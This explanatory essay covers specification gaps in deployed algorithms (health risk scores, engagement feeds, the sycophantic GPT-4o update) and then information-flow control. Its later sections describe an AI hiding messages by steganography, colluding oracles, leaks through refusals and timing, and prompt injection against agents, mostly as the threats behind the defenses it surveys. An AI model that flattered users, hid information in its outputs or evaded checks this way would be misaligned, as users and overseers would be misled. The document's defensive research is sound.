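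According to the best-known estimate, a correction would raise Black patients' share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The estimate comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. No hospital enrolled people this way, and a real algorithm has to predict next year's illnesses rather than look them up.

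The researchers also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, which gives a better idea of what is achievable:

| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients in the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Doctors had the final say on enrollment, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9 percent.

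The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the company changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. They tested the new version on the company's data and hoped to release it later, according to the paper. New York regulators called on UnitedHealth, which owns the algorithm, to stop using it or show that it was not a problem, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), but the company defended the product.

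### Social media feeds that maximize engagement

In 2023, Twitter ranked posts using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or staying on a post for two minutes. In the company's randomized tests, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether people also valued what they saw. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each post, including whether the user wanted to see more like it.

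The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (0.24) than those in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall (0.06), but they liked its political choices less (−0.18). This mild, real-world result resembles the theorem on omitted attributes, in which an optimizer gives up whatever its objective leaves out.

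An obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want, and Milli and colleagues simulated this with the same posts. Anger and hostility fell, but mainly because the new feed dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political posts that attacked the reader's opponents hardly changed. The simulation had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

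It is less clear whether ranking has a lasting effect on people's opinions. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party did not detectably change.

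Switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Among those who had used the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect. One reason may be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

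Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility toward the other party, but a more targeted change to a feed can affect that hostility. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to move posts with antidemocratic or hostile partisan content up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days, which changed how those users felt about the other party (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*).

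There is good evidence that engagement ranking selects angrier posts, but mixed evidence that it makes people hate their opponents. All these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, so like the small rent-subsidy pilot, they would miss an effect on the whole market, such as writers learning to post angrier things because anger gets attention.

Objections to a post can also lead a ranking algorithm to show more like it. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* describes a loop in which Democrats reply to posts that clash with their values, and the algorithm learns from the replies and shows them more such posts. The data fit this account, but no experiment has tested it yet.

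No single fix followed these studies. The largest consequences for a platform came from a different complaint, that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive for teenagers. A Los Angeles jury found against Meta, which appealed in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports. The settlement amount reflects legal risk and doesn't measure how much harm the platforms did.

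### A ChatGPT update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. In training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

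The update generally did well in offline tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well.

By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the older version the next day. The problem was probably discovered quickly largely because users could see the flattery in their own conversations. Patients whom the health algorithm passed over had no comparable way to notice that they had been.

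OpenAI's account doesn't include an estimate of how many people acted on bad advice, so the size of the harm is unknown. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block future launches over such behavior even when A/B tests looked good.

### Staff schedules that follow the customers

Scheduling software for shops forecasts how many customers will come and assigns just enough staff to serve them. The store avoids paying idle workers, but the workers' hours and income can change from week to week, often at short notice.

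In a randomized experiment, Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) tested steadier schedules at the clothing chain Gap. Nineteen of 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago introduced changes including fixed start and end times and, for many workers, the same shifts every week. According to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity*, sales rose by 3.3 percent and the stores used 1.8 percent less labor, so productivity rose by about 5.1 percent. Workers put in more effort and were late less often.

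If that is right, Gap's usual schedules weren't minimizing labor costs. Unstable hours made people less punctual and less productive, which raised the cost of serving each customer. This is a feedback effect, unlike the outside harm in the health case. A company that schedules all its stores the same way has no comparison that would reveal it.

The trial was small and changed several management practices at once rather than replacing the software, so it can't show how much of the instability the software caused. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Stable scheduling in retail is good for business and workers* raises the question of whether the market really drives the variation in schedules. The sales estimate also depends on the analysis. *The Stable Scheduling Study* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the experiment, put the increase in median sales at 7 percent.

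The result favored both Gap and its workers, but the company moved slowly. When the first report came out, Gap had earned nearly $3 million in extra revenue from the participating stores but had not committed to stable scheduling, according to HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds*.

### An aged-care algorithm that assessors can't override

Since November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much government-funded home care older Australians receive. An assessor records information about the person in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which applies fixed rules to calculate a funding level. The tool resembles a verified output more closely than the other systems do, although it isn't strictly an optimizer because it doesn't search for the best plan. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool*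 (2026) explains that the law requires funding levels to follow criteria, methods or procedures set out in official rules. A verifier could in principle prove that the tool calculates the prescribed level for every possible set of answers.

The main complaint is that this level may not match a person's needs, and that the assessor who can see the mismatch cannot change it. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* describes a Senate hearing on the tool where one senator asked why assessors were there at all if they couldn't override the algorithm and their qualitative input didn't count.

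When Open Forum published *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, about 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment, and an advocacy network had reported a 50 percent rise in requests for help over three months. Review requests rose nearly sixfold, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. These figures measure discontent rather than the tool's error rate. Requests might have risen partly because the program was new, or because assessors could no longer correct a bad result themselves. A better measure would be how often independent assessors disagreed with the tool in a random sample of cases.

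In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman decided to investigate automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the decision in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). The government has since added a way to escalate disputed cases, though not a full override, and a bill in the Senate would restore human oversight.

### Unknown, left out or overruled

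A variable can be missing because nobody knew it mattered, because people knew and left it out, or because someone measured it and others overruled the result. Only the first is purely a modeling failure. The closest example of it here is the effect of unstable hours on Gap's sales, although the workers knew their hours were unstable.

The health algorithm is mostly a case of leaving out variables that people knew about. Researchers had documented lower spending on Black patients for at least two decades, and diagnoses were already among the algorithm's inputs. But knowledge in a field doesn't always reach the person who writes the specification, and the developers may not have made the connection, since predicting cost was standard practice. An actuarial society compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

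Social media companies know that users don't always prefer what they click on, and many already survey users about individual posts. But survey answers are far scarcer than clicks, which makes them harder to predict and optimize. Scarce data is probably the most ordinary reason for leaving a variable out, and it would apply to formal models too, because a modeler needs data to justify each variable.

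GPT-4o fits two of the explanations. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for it. OpenAI then gave more weight to the A/B test than to its testers' unease, which the software developer Simon Willison considers the biggest mistake in the episode.

In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the Australian government decided to end assessors' power to override the tool, a check that people had expected to keep. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, described the result as a betrayal of what the group had intended, according to HelloCare (2026), a trade publication critical of the system. The evidence about Meta is weaker because it is one witness's testimony, not a court's finding. The witness said some of the company's safety tools were "designed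 to fail", according to Digital Journal's *Some of Meta's safety tools were 'designed to fail'* (2026).

These explanations call for different remedies. Better modeling can uncover an unknown variable. If people already know about a variable, someone has to insist on including it. If they have measured it and overruled the result, more modeling won't help.

Formal verification has one advantage over the process that OpenAI used. If the specification limits sycophancy, a model that exceeds the limit fails verification, however well it does in an A/B test. But people who can overrule testers can usually also remove the limit from the specification.

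### Why these cases give no failure rate

Each of these systems attracted attention because something seemed to have gone wrong. Software that works without trouble rarely gets that attention. Suppose that journalists report on one in five harmful systems and one in a thousand harmless ones. If 1 percent of all systems do harm, about 67 percent of the systems in the news will be harmful. If 10 percent do, the figure will be about 96 percent. In either case, someone who reads only the news will see mostly harmful systems and can't tell from the coverage how common they are.

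Collections of incidents have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database, for example, includes a news article about the health algorithm. In it, a researcher named Ghani describes unpublished comparisons of algorithms with human decisions in public health, criminal justice and education, in which the algorithms were biased but less so than the people. A list of incidents leaves out that comparison, so it can't show whether a flawed system was still an improvement.

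Failures that nobody notices are also missing from the news. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias only because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely get. Other systems may do similar damage without anyone having the data to detect it. The true rate of harm could be lower or higher than the news suggests.

The randomized experiments avoid part of this problem, because the researchers chose their outcomes before they knew the results and published the null findings too. Each experiment gives a fair estimate, but only for one platform or one chain of stores. To estimate a rate for deployed systems in general, researchers would have to choose systems at random, before anyone knew their effects, and examine each one as closely as Obermeyer and colleagues examined theirs.

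## Limiting an output's influence with information-flow properties

In all these cases, a system's output affected something its owners had left out of its target. One remedy is to limit what an output can affect, instead of listing harms one by one. Computer security researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, although their aim was to keep programs from leaking secrets.

### The confinement problem

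Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to keep a program that processes a customer's private data from leaking the data to the program's owner. A tax program, for instance, could save the customer's income in a file that the owner can open. It could also encode the income in the bill, or in a pattern of heavy and light computer use that another program detects through changes in its own speed. Lampson called this last kind of path a *covert channel* because it was not meant to carry information.

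Total isolation would stop the leaks, but Lampson considered it impractical. He suggested that the customer control what the program puts into a channel that could leak, for instance by calculating the bill from published prices. An easier option is to accept some leakage and cap it. A bill in a restricted format can carry only a few bits or tens of bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

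Lampson listed the leaks he could think of and doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. A modeler looking for omitted variables faces the same difficulty.

### Noninterference and pairs of runs

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined what it means for one user to have no influence on what another sees. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates their definition for a machine that takes commands and returns outputs. Suppose Alice and Bob share such a machine. Alice doesn't interfere with Bob if, for every sequence of commands α and every command b that Bob might give next,

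output(α, b) = output(purge(α), b),

where purge(α) is the same sequence with all of Alice's commands deleted.

A shared printer that numbers its jobs fails this test. If Alice prints a document and then Bob prints one, Bob's receipt reads "job 2". Without Alice's command, it would have read "job 1". Bob can't read her document, but he can tell that she printed something. Numbering each user's jobs separately would fix this.

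Most safety specifications apply to one run at a time. For example, one run in which a line exceeds its limit disproves the claim that no line ever does. But a receipt that reads "job 2" proves nothing until someone compares it with the receipt from another run. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) called a requirement on a whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*.

An ordinary verifier can check many information-flow properties through *self-composition*, the method from *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004). The engineer copies the program, renames every variable in the copy, and runs the two one after the other as a single program. Both halves get the same public inputs but may get different secrets. If the verifier proves that their public outputs always match, the secret has no effect on those outputs.

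A proof about a sound overapproximation normally carries over to the real system, but for some versions of noninterference it may not if the model is nondeterministic. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, the model allows a system to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Under this model, someone who sees a 1 learns nothing about the secret, since a 1 was possible whatever the secret was. But a real system that always outputs the secret also fits the model, and anyone who sees its output learns the secret.

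A stricter version requires the public outputs to look the same in every run that starts from the same public state. Proofs of that version do carry over, but a world model that leaves many things open will rarely satisfy it. Treating unknowns such as the weather as inputs, and giving both copies the same values for them, may be more practical.

### From secrets to side effects

We can apply noninterference to an AI system by putting its output in Alice's place and a protected part of the world in Bob's. Varying the output must then change nothing in the protected part. In the grid example, engineers might protect a hospital's power supply. The verifier would compare two copies of the world model with the same weather and equipment failures but different schedules, and prove that the hospital gets the same power in both. The engineers don't have to define how much power is good for a hospital,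 so this kind of specification is easier to write than a list of harms.

However, omitting a causal link from the model makes noninterference easier to prove. In the first grid model, which held demand fixed, a verifier could easily prove that the schedule has no influence on demand. A proof of noninterference is therefore only as reliable as the modeler's knowledge of the causal links.

The requirement is also too strict for most purposes, because a schedule is useless if changing it is not allowed to affect anything. Protecting only part of the world doesn't help if that part depends on something the output is supposed to change. For example, any useful power schedule will have some effect on household bills. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for AI agents. Strict noninterference would essentially forbid an agent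 from taking any publicly visible action after using a tool that might have read confidential data.

### Allowing some influence

*Declassification* is the deliberate release of protected information. Askarov, Barthe and colleagues write in *Report on safe information release* that information-flow security is practical only with declassification, and that the challenge is to tell intended releases from leaks. *Agent libOS* (2026) says a release policy can specify what information is released, who may release it, and where and when.

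*Violet* (2026), a logic for proving such properties, defines the "what". The engineer chooses a function d, and its value on the secret may become public. If two secrets have the same value of d, the public must not be able to tell them apart. For example, if a payroll program may reveal only the average salary, two payrolls with the same average must lead to the same public outputs.

For the power schedule, d could be the list of plant settings. Any two messages from the AI with the same settings would then need to have the same effects, so the AI couldn't influence anyone through its choice of words, the layout of the file or when it sends the file. But the property would still allow everything that follows from the settings themselves, including a price of $150. Rushby describes a similar arrangement for military secrets, which may move to a lower classification only through a trusted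 "downgrader". Proving that secrets take no other route doesn't determine which secrets the downgrader should let through.

Another way to relax noninterference is to measure how much information leaks. In *Composable Bounds on Information Flow from Distribution Differences*, Ando and Guttman define leakage as the difference between what an observer expects before and after seeing an output. A thief who guesses a random four-digit PIN is right one time in 10,000. If a program that knows the PIN gives one of N possible responses, seeing the response can raise the thief's chance to at most N in 10,000. The program therefore leaks at most log₂ N bits, which is one bit for two responses and ten bits for 1,024.

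### Proving that an answer is unique

Ammann has proposed a way to reduce an AI's influence to about one bit. The verifier would have to prove that a solution is correct and that no other solution is, so the AI can only choose between giving that solution and declining to answer.

The proposal is a defense against *steganography*, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking content. Suppose an AI schedules two plants with identical costs, which together must supply 100 MW each hour, in whole megawatts. There are 101 ways to split the load, so the AI has about 6.7 bits of choice per hour, or about 160 bits per day. That is enough to hide 20 characters of ordinary text in a schedule that passes every safety check. A tie-breaking rule, such as "use the first plant as much as possible", removes the choice.

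For a realistic grid, the specification would have to require the cheapest safe schedule and include a rule for breaking every tie, and the verifier would have to rule out every other schedule. That is usually much harder than checking that one schedule is safe. Many other tasks, such as writing a report or designing a bridge, have no natural unique answer. For such cases, Ammann suggests a weaker version that limits how much information the AI's choice among acceptable solutions can carry.

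A yes-or-no question about mathematics fits the idea better. An AI could write a proof containing a million arbitrary choices. A trusted program could then check the proof and delete it, so people would learn only that the statement is true.

### How much harm a limited choice can do

The number of possible outputs also limits the harm that even a malicious and perfectly informed AI can do by choosing among them:

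1. Let pᵢ be the probability that output i would cause harm if people always released it, whatever the circumstances.
2. The AI may know the circumstances and pick a harmful output whenever there is one. Harm can still occur only if at least one of the N outputs would be harmful.
3. The probability of that is at most p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N, which is N times the average.

So

P(harm) ≤ N × (average chance of harm per output).

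An AI's knowledge and bad intentions can make harm at most N times as likely as choosing uniformly at random among N possible outputs would. For example, if there are 1,024 possible outputs and their average probability of harm is one in a million, the probability of harm is at most about 0.001.

The argument makes no assumption about how an output causes harm, so it also covers paths that nobody has modeled. However, using it requires knowing the average. Releasing outputs at random could provide an estimate, but showing with 95 percent confidence that the average is below one in a million would take about three million harmless trials. Such trials would also miss harms that take years to appear.

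The bound weakens quickly as the number of bits of choice grows. If the average is one in a million, 20 bits make the bound useless, because 2²⁰ is more than a million. The daily schedule has 160 bits of choice, far more than that.

### Harmful answers, repeated questions and delays

A unique answer can still cause harm, even though uniqueness limits the AI's choice. The prime factors of a number are unique and easy to check, but if the number is part of a bank's public encryption key, publishing its factors could let criminals impersonate the bank. The AI had only one bit of choice, whether to answer, but the answer gives the public a long secret number. The chance of harm for "answer" is close to 1, so the average in the bound is high and the bound offers no protection.

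The same is true if the cheapest safe schedule leaves a household unable to pay for heating. That harm follows from the question, not from the AI's choice among several schedules, so the people who wrote the specification would have to prevent it.

Answers that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a low-bandwidth oracle, an AI that can answer only from a short list of answers people consider safe. Suppose people consider any message of up to five bits safe, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They might ask one AI for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half is on the safe list, but the two could form a dangerous message. The AIs might cooperate to send it if nobody can check the first half before asking for the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore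 recommend asking questions that people can divide into parts and check one at a time, and rewarding each answer independently of later ones.

An AI that answers or declines once a day could send up to 365 bits in a year through its pattern of refusals. If the operator switches the system off for the rest of the year at the second refusal, only 66,796 patterns are possible, and they can carry at most about 16 bits.

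An AI can also convey information through when it answers. If it can answer at any second within an hour, it can give the same answer at 3,600 different times, which adds almost 12 bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed time closes this channel, but the designers have to think of the channel first (seL4's confidentiality proof, for example, leaves out timing). Many definitions of noninterference, including the one in *Violet*, are also *termination-insensitive*, meaning they ignore whether a program finishes. A program can then leak a secret number by printing the numbers from zero upward and hanging when it reaches the secret.

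### Removing the reason to use a path

Instead of blocking a path from the output to the world, designers can try to make sure that the AI gains nothing from using it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* is an early design of this kind. It makes a prediction, and then one of two things happens:

- Usually, the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the prediction.
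- Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* occurs. Nobody ever reads the prediction, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle does best by announcing the expected value of F given E, where F is the quantity in question and E is the event that the answer is erased before anyone reads it. It can't gain by manipulating readers, because it gets no reward when anyone reads the answer.

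Readers still react to a counterfactual oracle's published predictions. In a small experiment, an oracle predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies, and investors responded to each published prediction. If a company would have earned 6 without a prediction and the oracle announced 6, the company earned 7.8. The oracle learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would earn if no one read its predictions, but publishing them changed the profits and made them wrong. By the experiment's formula, an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have announced 10.5, and the company would have earned 10.5. The counterfactual design removes the oracle's incentive to inflate its predictions, as consequence-invariant training is also meant to do, but publishing a prediction still raises profits by 30 percent.

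The design works only for questions whose outcomes the automatic system can measure without being open to manipulation. It also requires that people not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which everyone has read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the AI uses for planning.

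*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to systems that act. It calls a variable *delicate* if it is hard to say which of its values are good and easy to do damage by manipulating it, as with a person's political beliefs. An agent has an incentive to control such a variable if a causal path leads from its action through the variable to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tests for this by asking whether the agent's choice of influence on the variable would matter if it could make that choice separately from its other effects.

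A *path-specific objective* removes the incentive by scoring each action as if the delicate variable had developed as it would under a default action. In one example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

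Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender system, where users become more interested in whatever they see. The new objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if the variable is *stable*, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability seems hard to prove. Over several time steps, experiments alone can't identify the effects that the objective depends on, so designers also need assumptions or a simulator.

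When a plan will be verified, the planner should ignore customers' response in choosing it, but the verifier should still include that response. Suppose a planner could reduce demand, and so costs, by alarming customers with an exaggerated forecast. Scoring each plan as if customers had heard an ordinary forecast removes the incentive to exaggerate. But if the verifier uses the same assumption, it holds demand fixed and misses the overload that follows when customers do react.

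### Information-flow control for language-model agents

Developers have begun to build information-flow rules into AI agents that read email, browse the web and send payments. Their main concern is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. A language model reads trusted instructions and untrusted text as one sequence (*AgentSecBench*, 2026), so it may obey instructions in the untrusted text.

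FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy, such as "no payments based on untrusted text".

An agent would be of little use if one untrusted email blocked everything it did afterwards. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data from the model that plans, and lets a second model with no tools read it. When a user asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one, the second model can return just "yes" or "no". A policy may let the planner act on that answer, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into it. If the answer is yes, the planner passes the meeting's details to the calendar without reading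 them.

FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. It controls where data goes, but an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent uses and in what order.

Costa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planned attacks. Without policy checks, an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attackers' instructions. With checks, no attack achieved a result that the policies forbid. This is the share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

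| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES reduced the average completion rate across the four areas from 84 to 50 percent, partly because GPT-4o made mistakes with hidden data. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

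CaMeL, another system from 2025, has one model write a program from the user's request before any untrusted data arrives. A second model reads the data but can't change the program. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that CaMeL completes half as many banking tasks when its policy checks are on, and describe two leaks that remain.

The first leak comes from an assignment that the program skips. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, and changes it to false only if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that change, so CaMeL still treats the variable as public and allows an email that depends on it.

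The second leak comes from refusals. CaMeL runs inside an ordinary loop that tries again when a policy blocks a program, and nothing tracks information in that loop. Whether a policy blocked the program reveals only one bit, but an attacker who can trigger this check repeatedly can learn an entire secret. Twenty such bits are enough to find any balance under a million dollars to the nearest dollar.

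Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including agents that write and run their own code. The computer-checked proof covers the software that actually calls the language model. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does with its checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail, because the language lets a developer mark untrusted data as trusted.

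An agent's memory makes the problem harder, because an invoice saved on Monday can misdirect a payment on Tuesday. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) keeps labels attached to saved data and checks a complete plan before the agent carries out any of it. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but the checks reduced task completion from 53.0 to 29.0 percent. On a version with several connected requests, 0.2 percent of attacks succeeded, and task completion fell from 62.5 to 35.3 percent.

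The main reason was that the checks rejected plans in which outside data affected an important action. Better models alone won't prevent these rejections, since paying a bill requires using the amount and account number on the bill. An engineer can relax the rule for such cases, but then has to decide which outside data to trust.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) checks an agent's code before it runs instead of following data at run time, so agents can use a full programming language rather than the limited one that CaMeL accepts. The paper also notes that run-time labels are lost once a value enters the model's conversation.

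All these systems control information inside a computer. *Agent libOS* tracks where an agent's data came from and who may receive it, but explicitly doesn't control what recipients do after delivery. Even if perfect information-flow control ensured that an agent sent the power schedule only to the grid operator, the miners would still switch off when the price rose.

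## Where to draw the boundary of a world model

Someone has to decide which effects of a power schedule the world model will include. Decision theorists have studied a version of this problem since the 1950s. Researchers in formal verification have a different requirement for models, which is weaker in one way.

### Small worlds

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. A person lists the possible states of the world, works out each act's outcome in each state, and picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The states should cover everything that could matter to that person. Savage thought nobody could plan even a picnic this way, so people decide within a *small world*, which ignores some distinctions between states. "The brown egg is rotten" is one complete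 state of a small world with a single egg. In a larger world that includes the other eleven eggs in the box, each either good or rotten, it covers 2,048 states.

A small world is good enough if it leads to the same choice as the larger one. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. Living on the boat has a utility of 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, so the expected utility is 110. Staying home has a utility of 100, so the person should choose the boat.

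But the person also cares about money. Suppose that even with a seaworthy boat there is a 40 percent chance of running out of it, which would lower the utility of the year to 100:

| State | Probability | Boat | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaworthy, enough money | 0.3 | 200 | 100 |
| Seaworthy, money runs out | 0.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Not seaworthy | 0.5 | 20 | 100 |
| Expected utility | | 90 | 100 |

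Splitting one state in two reversed the choice, and would have done so for any chance of running out of money above 20 percent. The coarse model could have given the right answer if it had used a value of 160, the average of the two cases, for a year on a seaworthy boat. But a person who hadn't thought about money would have had no reason to pick 160.

As Thoma explains it, the philosopher James Joyce proposed that a person is rational to rely on a small world to the extent that they are justified in believing the larger world would give the same answer. That belief needs evidence from outside the small world. Savage ran into this difficulty when he showed that a small world can satisfy all his rules of consistency and still assign the wrong probabilities to events. He thought this unlikely in practice but could not find a usable test for it.

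Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) compares the problem to geometry. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees, as Euclid's axioms imply, but those of a triangle drawn across a large part of the earth's surface can add up to much more. Euclid's proof is correct for flat surfaces, and the field is small enough to pass for one. In Binmore's account, Savage limited his theory to small worlds because it requires people to work out in advance how every possible piece of news would affect their beliefs. In a large world, something may happen whose implications nobody has explored, and a sensible person may then have to rethink the whole model.

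Savage's states also have to be outside the person's control. In the grid example, "demand is 540 megawatts" can't be a state because the schedule affects demand, but "customers switch off when the price passes $100" can be one. Similarly, for a cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg ruins an omelet, Savage made the answer part of the state.

### Possibilities nobody has considered

Later work deals with people who are unaware of some possibilities. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if that person could factor it into a decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, an engineer who once read about cryptocurrency miners but doesn't think of them while building a grid model may be unaware of them.

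Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give conditions under which such a person still chooses well. Let u be the value of the consequences the person considers, and v the value of those they don't. Total utility must have the form

u + v + k × u × v,

where k is a constant small enough that neither part can reverse the preferences within the other. The facts the person considers must also be statistically independent of the facts they don't (unless k is zero, in which case the values simply add up). The best choice in the small world is then part of the best choice in the large one.

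This theorem also rules out the grid problem by assuming that the value v never depends on the choice the person is making inside the small world, though it may depend on decisions and facts outside it. When the choice is a schedule and v includes whether households can afford heating, the assumption fails if the schedule raises the price.

Grant and Quiggin also observe that formal decision methods are so demanding that people can apply them to only a few propositions, whereas people reasoning informally can consider many loosely defined factors. Informal reviewers may therefore notice effects that a more rigorous analysis leaves out.

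### Sound abstraction

A verified plan doesn't have to be the best choice in the larger world. Its proof carries over if the model allows everything that can really happen. Dalrymple and colleagues call a model with this property a *sound abstraction* and state the condition as

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g.

Here f describes how the real world changes in one step, a translates a real state into the model's terms, and g describes how the model changes in one step. The left side of the formula applies f and then translates the result, while the right side translates the starting state and then applies g. If we leave out the probabilities in the original, ⪯ means that every result on the left is also a possible result on the right.

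This is enough to carry a proof from the model to the world:

1. The world starts in a state that the model can describe.
2. Whatever happens next, the model allows a step to a matching description.
3. The same holds at every later step, so every real history has a matching history in the model.
4. If no history in the model contains an overload, no real history does either, provided the translation always describes an overloaded line as overloaded.

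The condition doesn't depend on causes, so a range can cover the effect of an omitted variable without naming it. For example, if a model allows local demand to take any value from 440 to 560 megawatts (MW), it doesn't matter whether demand falls within that range because miners react to the price, because other customers react to the forecast, or for a reason nobody has considered.

### What a wider range costs

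Suppose neighboring districts need at least 850 MW from the district in the grid example, and its line can still carry at most 1,000 MW. The flow on the line is what the plants produce minus what local customers use. The verifier has to find the flow acceptable for every level of demand the model allows:

| Local demand in the model | Production the verifier can approve |
|---|---|
| Exactly 540 MW | 1,390 to 1,540 MW |
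| Anything from 440 to 560 MW | 1,410 to 1,440 MW |
| Anything from 400 to 600 MW | None |

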